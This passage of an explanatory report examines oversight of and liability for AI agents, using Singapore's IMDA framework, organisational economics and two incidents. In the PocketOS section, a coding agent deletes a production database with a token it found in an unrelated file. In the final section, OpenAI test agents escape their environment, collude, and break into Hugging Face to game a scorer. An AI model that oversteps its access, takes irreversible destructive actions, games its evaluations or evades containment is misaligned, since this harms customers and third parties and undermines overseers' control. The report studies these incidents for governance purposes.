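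- Implement technical controls and processes. The company tests the agent, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
- Enable end-user responsibility. The company tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and trains the employees who work with it.

IMDA assesses risk by separating an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). The invoice agent could follow a strict procedure and still do serious damage, because its action-space includes the bank account. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software to limits written in the agent's instructions, so a company that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block the tool rather than just telling the agent not to use it.

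The launch statement from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explicitly states that compliance is voluntary, though organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

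In May, member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger, but its reply was firmer than IMDA's text in telling organizations not to allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. In July, another member asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. MDDI (2026) pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines and made no commitment. According to Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database by October, and Singapore's government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous agents.

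The framework could still matter in court. Cheong and colleagues argued that AI agents have no profession to set a standard of reasonable care. A judge deciding whether a deployer was careless might look at IMDA's recommendations instead, much as judges look at industry codes, though no court seems to have done so yet.

### Teams, suppliers and users

IMDA divides responsibility within the company among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It offers this only as an illustration, since companies differ. Set against the five oversight duties, the division looks like this:

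| Duty | IMDA's illustration | At the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and set limits | Leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access | The owner |
| Equip | Product teams design and test the agent; security teams set minimum safeguards | Mostly the agent product developer; the firm chooses the settings and supplies the bank login |
| Watch and stop | Product teams monitor the agent; security teams respond to attacks; users report faults | The purchasing manager, who sees what the product shows |
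| Keep records | No team named, though IMDA asks for logs elsewhere | The agent product developer and the bank |
| Answer for harm | The deploying organization and the people who oversee the agent | The furniture maker |

PwC Singapore contributed an example in which four groups look after a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, an engineering team builds and monitors the system, and the specialists who use the drafts check them. This arrangement fits a large company best. A furniture maker with forty employees has none of these teams, so most of the work a product team would do falls to its supplier.

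IMDA advises deployers to settle each side's obligations in the supplier contract. They should also ask the supplier to disclose how the agent handles data, and to provide logs of the tools it used and access keys that open only what the task needs. A deployer that can't get these should look for another product or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD is stricter about agents built into other companies' software. By default it confines each one to its own vendor's product, because the vendor will have tested it there but perhaps not across several companies' systems. A customer of MSD's size can insist on such things, but the furniture maker will usually have to accept the product as it comes and decide whether to connect it to the bank account.

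The government is starting to apply the same idea to its own agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that GovTech, the agency that builds the state's digital services, is developing an internal registry of agents and the officers responsible for them. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us."

### Where a person has to approve

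IMDA accepts that nobody can continuously oversee every step of every agent. It asks companies to define checkpoints at which the agent must wait for approval, and suggests four kinds of action that might need it. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in medicine or law. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. The other two kinds are unusual actions, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's task, and actions that exceed a limit set by the user, such as purchases above a certain amount.

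On a strict reading, the purchasing manager would have to approve every invoice, because payments count as irreversible. The agent would then save the firm the typing and comparing, but the manager would still have to decide on each payment. But elsewhere IMDA describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The firm treated its clerk the same way, and most firms will probably prefer this arrangement.

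The software company Dayos shows how a deployer can sort actions in practice. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

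The scheme is sensible, but sorting actions into tiers is harder than it looks. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers every action involved reversible. The company can withdraw access it should never have granted, but the person will still know what they read in the meantime. In this tier, the user confirms the agent's proposal, and that user is presumably the employee who asked for the access. A designated reviewer audits a sample afterwards.

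A checkpoint is also worth little if the person at it approves everything. IMDA worries about automation bias, and suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take. A low rejection rate or a very short review may mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that the agent is good and the cases are easy. A company could test reviewers more directly by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue, with the bank transfer disabled, and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray pictures.

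### Separating those who act from those who approve

The idea of a checkpoint long predates AI agents. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how large organizations survive when the people who run them don't bear the losses. They divided a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (checking the result). They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management" and ratification and monitoring as "decision control."

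They answer that such organizations give management and control to different people. In a large company, the executives propose and carry out an investment, while the board approves it and reviews how it turned out. A small business can do without this separation. If the owner of a workshop chooses a saw, buys it and judges whether it was worth the money, no one else needs to check her decisions, because she bears the loss.

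An AI agent bears no loss, so by this reasoning it shouldn't control the decisions it manages. In the invoice example, the agent can prepare and send a payment, but someone else should approve it and compare the bank statement with the orders. IMDA's framework lists four levels of human involvement, which differ mainly in who ratifies the agent's actions. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps such as payments, and at the third, only critical ones. At the highest level, the agent needs no approval and people may audit its work afterwards, so the company still monitors the agent but no longer ratifies its actions.

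A person can ratify a whole class of an agent's actions in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists which employees' records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks each action against these terms, which the agent can't widen, and blocks whatever falls outside them. A wrong payment within the terms would still go through, so someone has to monitor the results.

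Some companies give the control steps to a second AI system, and IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents. A second system can check work much faster than any person, but it doesn't guarantee the separation that Fama and Jensen described. If both systems run on the same model, they may misread the same forged letterhead for the same reason. A check that shares less with the agent, such as a fixed rule that compares account numbers with last year's, may be more useful than a more sophisticated one.

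### Who really decides

A person can approve a decision that someone else made. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Whoever has the information tends to have real authority.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. The boss learns the values with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with effort, and effort is costly. The boss has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his interests partly match hers. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate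 therefore decides with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the purchasing manager independently knows whether a payment is right with probability *E* = 0.2, and the clerk knows with probability *e* = 0.9. The clerk then decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the payments, though the manager signs all of them. How much this matters depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence (α), the probability that the subordinate's favourite project also suits the boss. If the boss gains *B* from her own favourite project, her expected gain is *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*, minus the disutility of her effort. A manager with a trustworthy clerk therefore loses little by signing payments without reading them.

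The model also implies that if a boss looks into everything, her subordinates will stop bringing her ideas, which is a reason not to check too closely. A subordinate benefits from being well informed only when the boss doesn't overrule him, so his reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E*.

This last drawback largely disappears with an AI agent, which will prepare invoices just as carefully if someone is going to read them, so the company can check as closely as its resources allow. But Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and a person supervising a fast agent is often overloaded and hurried. A supervisor with formal but not real authority may also take the blame for a decision she barely influenced, like the people in Elish's crumple zones.

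The manager's information may also come from the agent. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, which help a tired reader. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains a complicated command in plain language before asking permission to run it. But if the agent's summary of an invoice omits the changed account number, a manager who relies on it has no independent information, and *E* is close to zero however long she looks. The approval screen should take the old and new account numbers directly from the firm's records.

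Workday, the defendant in *Mobley*, contributed a case study on this subject. In the factsheets for its own recruiting agent, Workday tells users that the agent reviews candidates but can't make hiring decisions. This describes the agent's formal authority. Chang's test for whether a vendor is the employer's legal agent looks at real authority, meaning how much weight recruiters give a score in practice, which a factsheet can't establish.

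### When pay, checks and penalties don't work

An employer normally keeps a clerk honest by rewarding good work, checking it occasionally, and dismissing or suing a clerk who cheats. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might work poorly on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must consult the user, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. A human trader would settle these questions partly by considering their bonus, their reputation and the risk of prosecution.

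The argument is strongest on incentives and enforcement because, as Cheong and colleagues also argued, an AI agent has nothing to lose. Training shapes a model's behaviour through something like reward, but the model developer controls that training, not the furniture maker. An agent is in one respect easier to monitor than a person, because a company can log everything it does without the objections that employees would raise, although there will be far more to read.

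Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles: designers should consider people besides the agent's user (inclusivity), outsiders should be able to see what agents do (visibility), and people and companies should pay for the harm agents cause (liability). These are aims for lawmakers and developers. IMDA's framework suggests more immediate substitutes for use within a company.

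Testing and fixed limits can partly replace incentives. A company can run an agent through the same invoice a thousand times before deploying it, which it couldn't do with a new clerk before hiring them, and IMDA recommends testing the whole sequence of steps repeatedly. In one trial, Google and several Singapore agencies had an agent fill in applications for social assistance to see whether it would leave out personal details that the form didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. The testers found from its logged reasoning that it sometimes treated everything it had been given as required, so they could write a more specific instruction. In October, Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the government had released a starter kit for such tests.

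With an agent, enforcement means taking away access. A company can cancel an agent's credentials at once, without notice or a hearing, provided it knows which credentials the agent holds. IMDA adds the useful default that an agent doesn't act when the approver can't be reached.

### What one reviewer can check

An AI agent can act faster than a person can check its work. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer checks one a minute for six hours. She would get through 360, or 18 percent. Checking every action would take six reviewers, and most of them would spend the day approving harmless ones.

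If she picks her 360 at random, she has an 82 percent chance of missing a single fraudulent payment. But if the agent makes the same mistake ten times that day, the chance that she misses all ten is 0.82 to the tenth power, or about 14 percent. Random checks are therefore fairly good at revealing an error the agent repeats, even though they would miss most one-off bad payments.

Now suppose that only 5 percent of the actions can't be undone, and she reviews just those. She has 360 minutes to check 100 actions, or 3.6 minutes for each. In that time she can open the invoice, compare the account number with the last one, and sometimes ring the supplier. Alternatively, she could spend three minutes on each and use the remaining hour to sample 60 of the other 1,900 actions. That is only 3 percent, but over ten working days the samples would almost certainly include at least one instance of a mistake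 that the agent makes ten times a day.

This assumes that something flags the right 100 actions. If the flagging misses 10 percent of the irreversible actions, ten go through every day without review. If it also flags 5 percent of the reversible ones by mistake, that adds 95 to the queue. She then has 185 to check and less than two minutes for each.

If the agent decides for itself which actions need approval, it has real authority over its own supervision. A separate classifier is better but still makes mistakes. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic described one that decides whether its coding agent may proceed without asking the user. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17 percent through. A small company may do best with a cruder rule that flags every use of certain tools, such as the bank's transfer function. This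 will delay many routine payments, but the agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

The agent also has to wait for the reviewer's answer. A payment flagged at seven in the evening will stay in the queue until morning, and the firm might miss an early-payment discount. If managers respond by letting the agent proceed after an hour without an answer, it no longer needs the reviewer's approval to pay.

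### How people delegate and supervise

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally alert all day and that whoever instructed the agent wanted it to behave properly. Experiments and usage data cast some doubt on both assumptions.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested the second assumption in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75 percent were honest. Only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they just set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

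The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language and compared how human and AI agents responded. Human agents fully obeyed dishonest instructions roughly 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed roughly 60 to 95 percent of the time. An explicit ban on cheating in the particular task reduced the models' obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

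Die rolls worth a few cents are very different from a company's accounts, and newer models may refuse more often. The difference between rules and goals still matters, because companies use agents so that they can set a goal and leave the method open. A sales manager who would never tell a clerk to mislead a customer might tell an agent to maximise renewals and not ask how. Fama and Jensen's separation helps here too, since someone who doesn't earn the commission can approve the agent's instructions. A company could also require managers to write down which methods they rule out, which would bring the task closer to the rule-writing version of the experiment.

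The best data on supervisors' attention come from people who use agents to write software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) compared with 5 percent for new users, so the rise in automatic approval does not by itself show growing complacency.

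In Fama and Jensen's terms, these users had moved from ratification to monitoring. Instead of approving each step, they intervened when they saw something going wrong. For a programmer that is often reasonable, because version control, which saves earlier copies of the code, makes most mistakes easy to undo, but it would be a bad habit in someone supervising payments. The figures also can't show whether the interruptions caught real errors. Nor can they show whether practice changed people's behaviour, because those who carried on to 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

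When users did face approval requests, they approved 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's description of auto mode. By IMDA's measure, an override rate of 7 percent might suggest that users approved requests without checking them, but it might equally suggest that the agent usually proposed something sensible. GovTech found the requests so tiring that it now lets its programmers run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, where some commands no longer need approval.

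Anthropic also studied the actions of agents that other companies built on its models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, which would be 16 of the reviewer's 2,000. This is encouraging for anyone planning to check only irreversible actions. But a Claude model classified the actions, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system, and about half of the activity was software engineering. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

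Reviewers also have to know the work well enough to spot a mistake. IMDA warns that employees may lose what it calls tradecraft as agents take over the junior tasks people learn from. A newer experiment gives this some support. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The tool was a chat assistant, and the quiz came straight after the task, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of working alongside an agent for years. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier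 models are becoming harder to oversee.

IMDA recommends that companies identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and practice to keep those skills. At the furniture maker, the purchasing manager might process one week's invoices by hand every few months. This would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but she would still know what a normal bill from the timber supplier looks like.

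## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS, the deployer, had relied on limits written in the agent's instructions, whereas IMDA prefers limits enforced by software. Cursor made the agent product, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data and carried out the deletion.

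### Nine seconds and a weekend

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the fullest account. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote it while he was still trying to recover the data. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes.

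The agent sent a single request to Railway's API. Railway then deleted the volume holding the production data (the live records customers were using) and the backups attached to it, without asking anyone to confirm. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Some reports date it to 25 April, but Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, which would be 24 April, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the same date.

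On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so every reservation and sign-up since then was missing. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a thirty-hour outage, but in Crane's post, thirty hours is how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data.

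Railway recovered the data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of fire or hardware failure, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The AI Incident Database also records that Railway helped recover data. The lasting damage was therefore probably a bad weekend, a lot of manual work and some lost business.

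Railway also changed its API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through Railway's website already did. In its notice of 1 May, Railway (2026) said it made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony.

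The agent's explanation of its actions is weak evidence. When asked to explain itself, a language model writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, which in this case included the rules, the command and the user's angry messages. It has no reliable way to determine what produced the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advised some scepticism because part of the story came from the chatbot.

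Other parts of the account are better supported. Crane and Railway were in dispute, yet they agree on the command, where the agent found the token and the immediate deletion. Crane is the only source for the token's original purpose and for most of the reported disruption to his customers. The only evidence that the agent believed it was deleting test data is its own reply. Dividing responsibility among the companies depends much less on that belief than on what the agent was able to do and who had made it possible.

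The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which barred the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a version-control program, and deleting a volume at a cloud host isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply. But any human programmer would have understood that it also ruled out deleting the volume, which is far worse. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which it plainly broke if its account is right. Crane says the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own.

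### The token

PocketOS authorised the work and chose the agent. Its best defence is that it followed the vendors' recommendations by paying for the most capable model on offer and writing safety rules into the project. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. Crane never meant to give it that access, since the task was in staging. But the agent could read the files on a developer's machine, and one of them contained a working key to production.

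Crane and Railway disagree about that key. Crane says that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, and that the page where he created his token had no warning about this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A customer can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more power than the job required.

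They may both be right, because Railway's narrower tokens work in fewer places, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service, and by Abdelwahab's description, a token confined to production could still have deleted the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions, but designed them for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, not for a key that a programmer keeps in a file.

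On the equipping duty, PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent but didn't know how much the token could do. Railway knew that, but not where customers kept their tokens. Users in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, divide the blame in much the same way. One says that customers will be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file, and another asks for tokens with a narrower scope.

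### Asking first, or waiting

Cursor could have made the agent ask before it sent the request. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging a production environment. He also lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent does. Crane's post doesn't say whether he had set the agent to run commands without approval. If he had, Cursor's best reply would be that it offered a check and its customer turned it off.

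An approval request might not have helped much. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. A programmer who believed the agent was cleaning up the staging environment could easily have approved it. Railway was better placed to ask for confirmation because its records linked the volume to a running service.

Railway's defence is that its API worked as it should. The request carried a valid token, and customers rely on such requests taking effect at once because automatic scripts send them when nobody is there to confirm. Its documentation also warned that deletion was permanent. But Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), another customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, without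 mentioning an agent. A Railway employee explained, apparently before the PocketOS incident, that the recovery window applied only to the website, so Railway knew that the API lacked this protection. According to Crane, on 23 April Railway was also promoting a new way to connect AI agents to its service.

Crane wants every destructive request to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. This would have prevented the deletion, but it would also block a legitimate script that runs at three in the morning, when no one is awake to reply. Delaying the deletion is better here. No one could have intervened in the nine seconds it took, but Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. With a two-day delay, he could have reversed the deletion that afternoon. A delay works because Railway can keep a deleted volume at little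 cost. It would be less useful for a payment, because the supplier may need the money that day.

### Backups, records and the people at the counter

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation said that wiping the volume would delete them. Crane thinks it misleading to call such copies backups. That is fair, but a software company that holds other firms' bookings should read the documentation and keep a recent copy elsewhere. Railway eventually recovered the data from offsite copies, but for more than a day it couldn't tell its customer whether it would be able to do so.

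Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request just as it would treat one from a deployment script. Railway's logs presumably showed only that a valid token had deleted a volume. The information that an AI agent had sent the request came from PocketOS.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to have known nothing, because it never saw PocketOS's files, token or contract with Railway. Cursor also decided which tools the model could use. But Anthropic could train the model to stop and ask when a credential fails instead of looking for another one. This would protect every company that uses the model, in any product. Crane put off discussing the model's share of responsibility until a later post.

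Railway was accountable to PocketOS, PocketOS to the rental firms, and the rental firms to the drivers at the counter. Each company dealt with its own customers, so most of the work of fixing the problems fell on small businesses that had no say over the token, the agent or the API.

### What AB 316 rules out

Suppose one of those rental firms sued in California. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author had chatbots in mind as well as agents. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into harming themselves.

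PocketOS used the agent, Cursor developed it and Anthropic developed the model, so none of them could defend itself simply by saying that the agent acted on its own. The ban on that defense probably doesn't cover Railway, which only received the request. That may not matter much, because Railway would want to argue instead that the people who ran the agent caused the loss.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the Senate amended the bill to make this clear (California Legislature, 2025). So AB 316 doesn't determine which of the four companies should pay.

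It may also leave room for a version of the argument it bans. PocketOS can't say that the agent did it alone, but it can say that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent searching through unrelated files for a key. This second claim is close to the first, but it depends on what the company could reasonably have foreseen, which changes with experience. The claim was perhaps plausible in April 2026. After the publicity about PocketOS, a company will have a harder time making it.

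### Negligence, product liability and contract

Courts ordinarily divide such a loss under negligence law. California's general rule, quoted in the Legislature's analysis, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. A court would first ask what each company could have done.

| Precaution | Who could have taken it | Probable result |
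|---|---|---|
| Keep the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent could not have made the request |
| Offer a token that can only change domains | Railway | Railway would have refused the request |
| Require approval for requests to outside services | Cursor, or PocketOS through its settings | A programmer would have seen the command, but perhaps approved it |
| Train the model to ask when a credential fails | Anthropic | The agent would have asked PocketOS what to do |
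| Delay deletions by 48 hours | Railway | PocketOS would have undone the deletion that afternoon |
| Keep a daily copy with another company | PocketOS | The rental firms would have lost a day of bookings, not three months |

Almost any of these precautions would have prevented most of the harm, so causation alone doesn't single out one company. The argument would be about which omissions were careless. Storing a powerful token in plain text looks careless, and so does leaving the API without the recovery window that the website already had. Railway's later fix couldn't be used to prove its negligence, because California excludes evidence of repairs made after an accident so that companies aren't afraid to make them. That rule doesn't exclude the forum post of 13 April.

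A jury can then divide the fault. Suppose it assigns 40 percent to PocketOS, 35 percent to Railway, 20 percent to Cursor and 5 percent to Anthropic, and that a rental firm lost $10,000. California makes each liable defendant responsible for all of a claimant's economic loss. The firm could therefore collect the full $10,000 from Railway, which would have to recover $6,500 from the other three. If PocketOS sued over its own loss of $50,000, it would get no more than $30,000, because it was 40 percent at fault.

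The rental firms may struggle to reach that stage because California courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. The firms lost bookings and working hours, and nobody was hurt. They might argue that the deletion damaged their property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

In a product liability claim, the rental firms would have to show that a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, rather than that a company was careless. The possible defects are an API that deletes live data at once, a token page that doesn't explain what the token can do, and an agent that searches for keys. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product, and product liability generally excludes purely financial loss. The firms would do no better under the EU's directive because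 it doesn't cover data used for work, as Hennis (2026) points out about a similar example in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*.

That makes the contracts important. The rental firms have a contract with PocketOS, and PocketOS has contracts with Cursor and Railway. It may have none with Anthropic if it bought the model through Cursor. A claim would depend on what each contract promised about availability and backups, and on how far it limited damages. Software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over some recent period. If PocketOS paid Railway $200 a month and the cap was a year's fees, it could recover at most $2,400, however much it lost that weekend, and it could still owe its own customers more. PocketOS, the smallest company in the chain and the one with the least power to negotiate, might then bear most of the loss.

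A claim based on Cursor's advertising could avoid some of these limits. If PocketOS bought the product because of the promised guardrails, it might claim misrepresentation, although Cursor's documentation says only that the guardrails "can" stop dangerous commands. A regulator would also find it easiest to act against false advertising. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has reduced its enforcement over what AI products do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

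### Ferguson's hammer

WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson's remarks on AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". When companies had announced that an agent escaped their control, he said, the audit trails showed that it had followed someone's instructions, and the person to punish was "the man who wielded the hammer".

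In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest message so far from an administration official on liability for agents. Ferguson also said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has. His remarks are not binding, and they were about AI companies' security incidents, not PocketOS.

They fit PocketOS badly. Crane asked for a routine fix in staging, and by his account nobody asked the agent to delete anything. An audit trail would show that the agent did something it had been told, at least in spirit, not to do. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, tries to defend Ferguson's point by separating instructions from access. The agent broke its written rules but used only access that people had given it. That is right, and it means the agent was not beyond human control.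 But it doesn't settle who is to blame, because PocketOS, Railway and Cursor each supplied part of the access.

Hennis reads Ferguson as placing liability on whoever gave the instruction, and makes the deployer responsible for the agent's task and credentials and the developer responsible for its design. Under that division, PocketOS would be responsible for the token. But Railway, which designed how both the token and the deletion worked, neither developed nor deployed the agent.

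The comparison with a tool is still useful, though it supports a conclusion Ferguson didn't draw. We hold the owner responsible when a hammer hits what they aimed at, but if a power saw starts while its owner is reaching for the switch, we ask whether the manufacturer made it badly and whether the owner should have unplugged it. An agent that disregards its instructions is more like the saw. Treating agents as tools therefore doesn't excuse their makers, and in a case like this one it may be a reason to hold them responsible.

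Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case suggests how he might approach such a case. The FTC had penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. PocketOS wasn't misusing anything, so that objection wouldn't protect Cursor or Railway. Ferguson also wrote, according to Zweifel-Keegan, that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people couldn't avoid. PocketOS might have avoided its loss by storing the token more carefully, but the rental firms couldn't have avoided theirs because they didn't know the token or the agent existed.

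Forkast reports that the FTC has not yet applied its recent AI policies to the behavior of deployed agents. Within days of the Austin event, however, news reports said that the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

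## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The best-known escape from a test environment took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, set the agents to work and given them their tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, each of four companies could point to something another had done. Hugging Face was a third party with no contract for the test, so it had no chance to demand limits, logs or compensation in advance. There is little doubt that OpenAI held the oversight duties, so the main questions are how careful such a company has to be and whether it should pay for the damage even if it was careful.

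### What the agents did

To measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a practice target. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, though OpenAI had not meant them to be able to communicate. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it.

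Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and soon did so together. Wijk and colleagues infer from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders were after answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also seem to have misunderstood the scorer, because OpenAI had apparently never built the check they were trying to get past.

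The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of motive than the explanation Jer Crane got from his coding agent after the deletion, because these agents wrote it while deciding what to do. Evidence of motive is more useful for preventing the next attack than for deciding who should pay, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents wanted.

The known damage was fairly small. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other models, datasets or applications its customers use were affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening and found out days later from Hugging Face.

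### Six days at OpenAI

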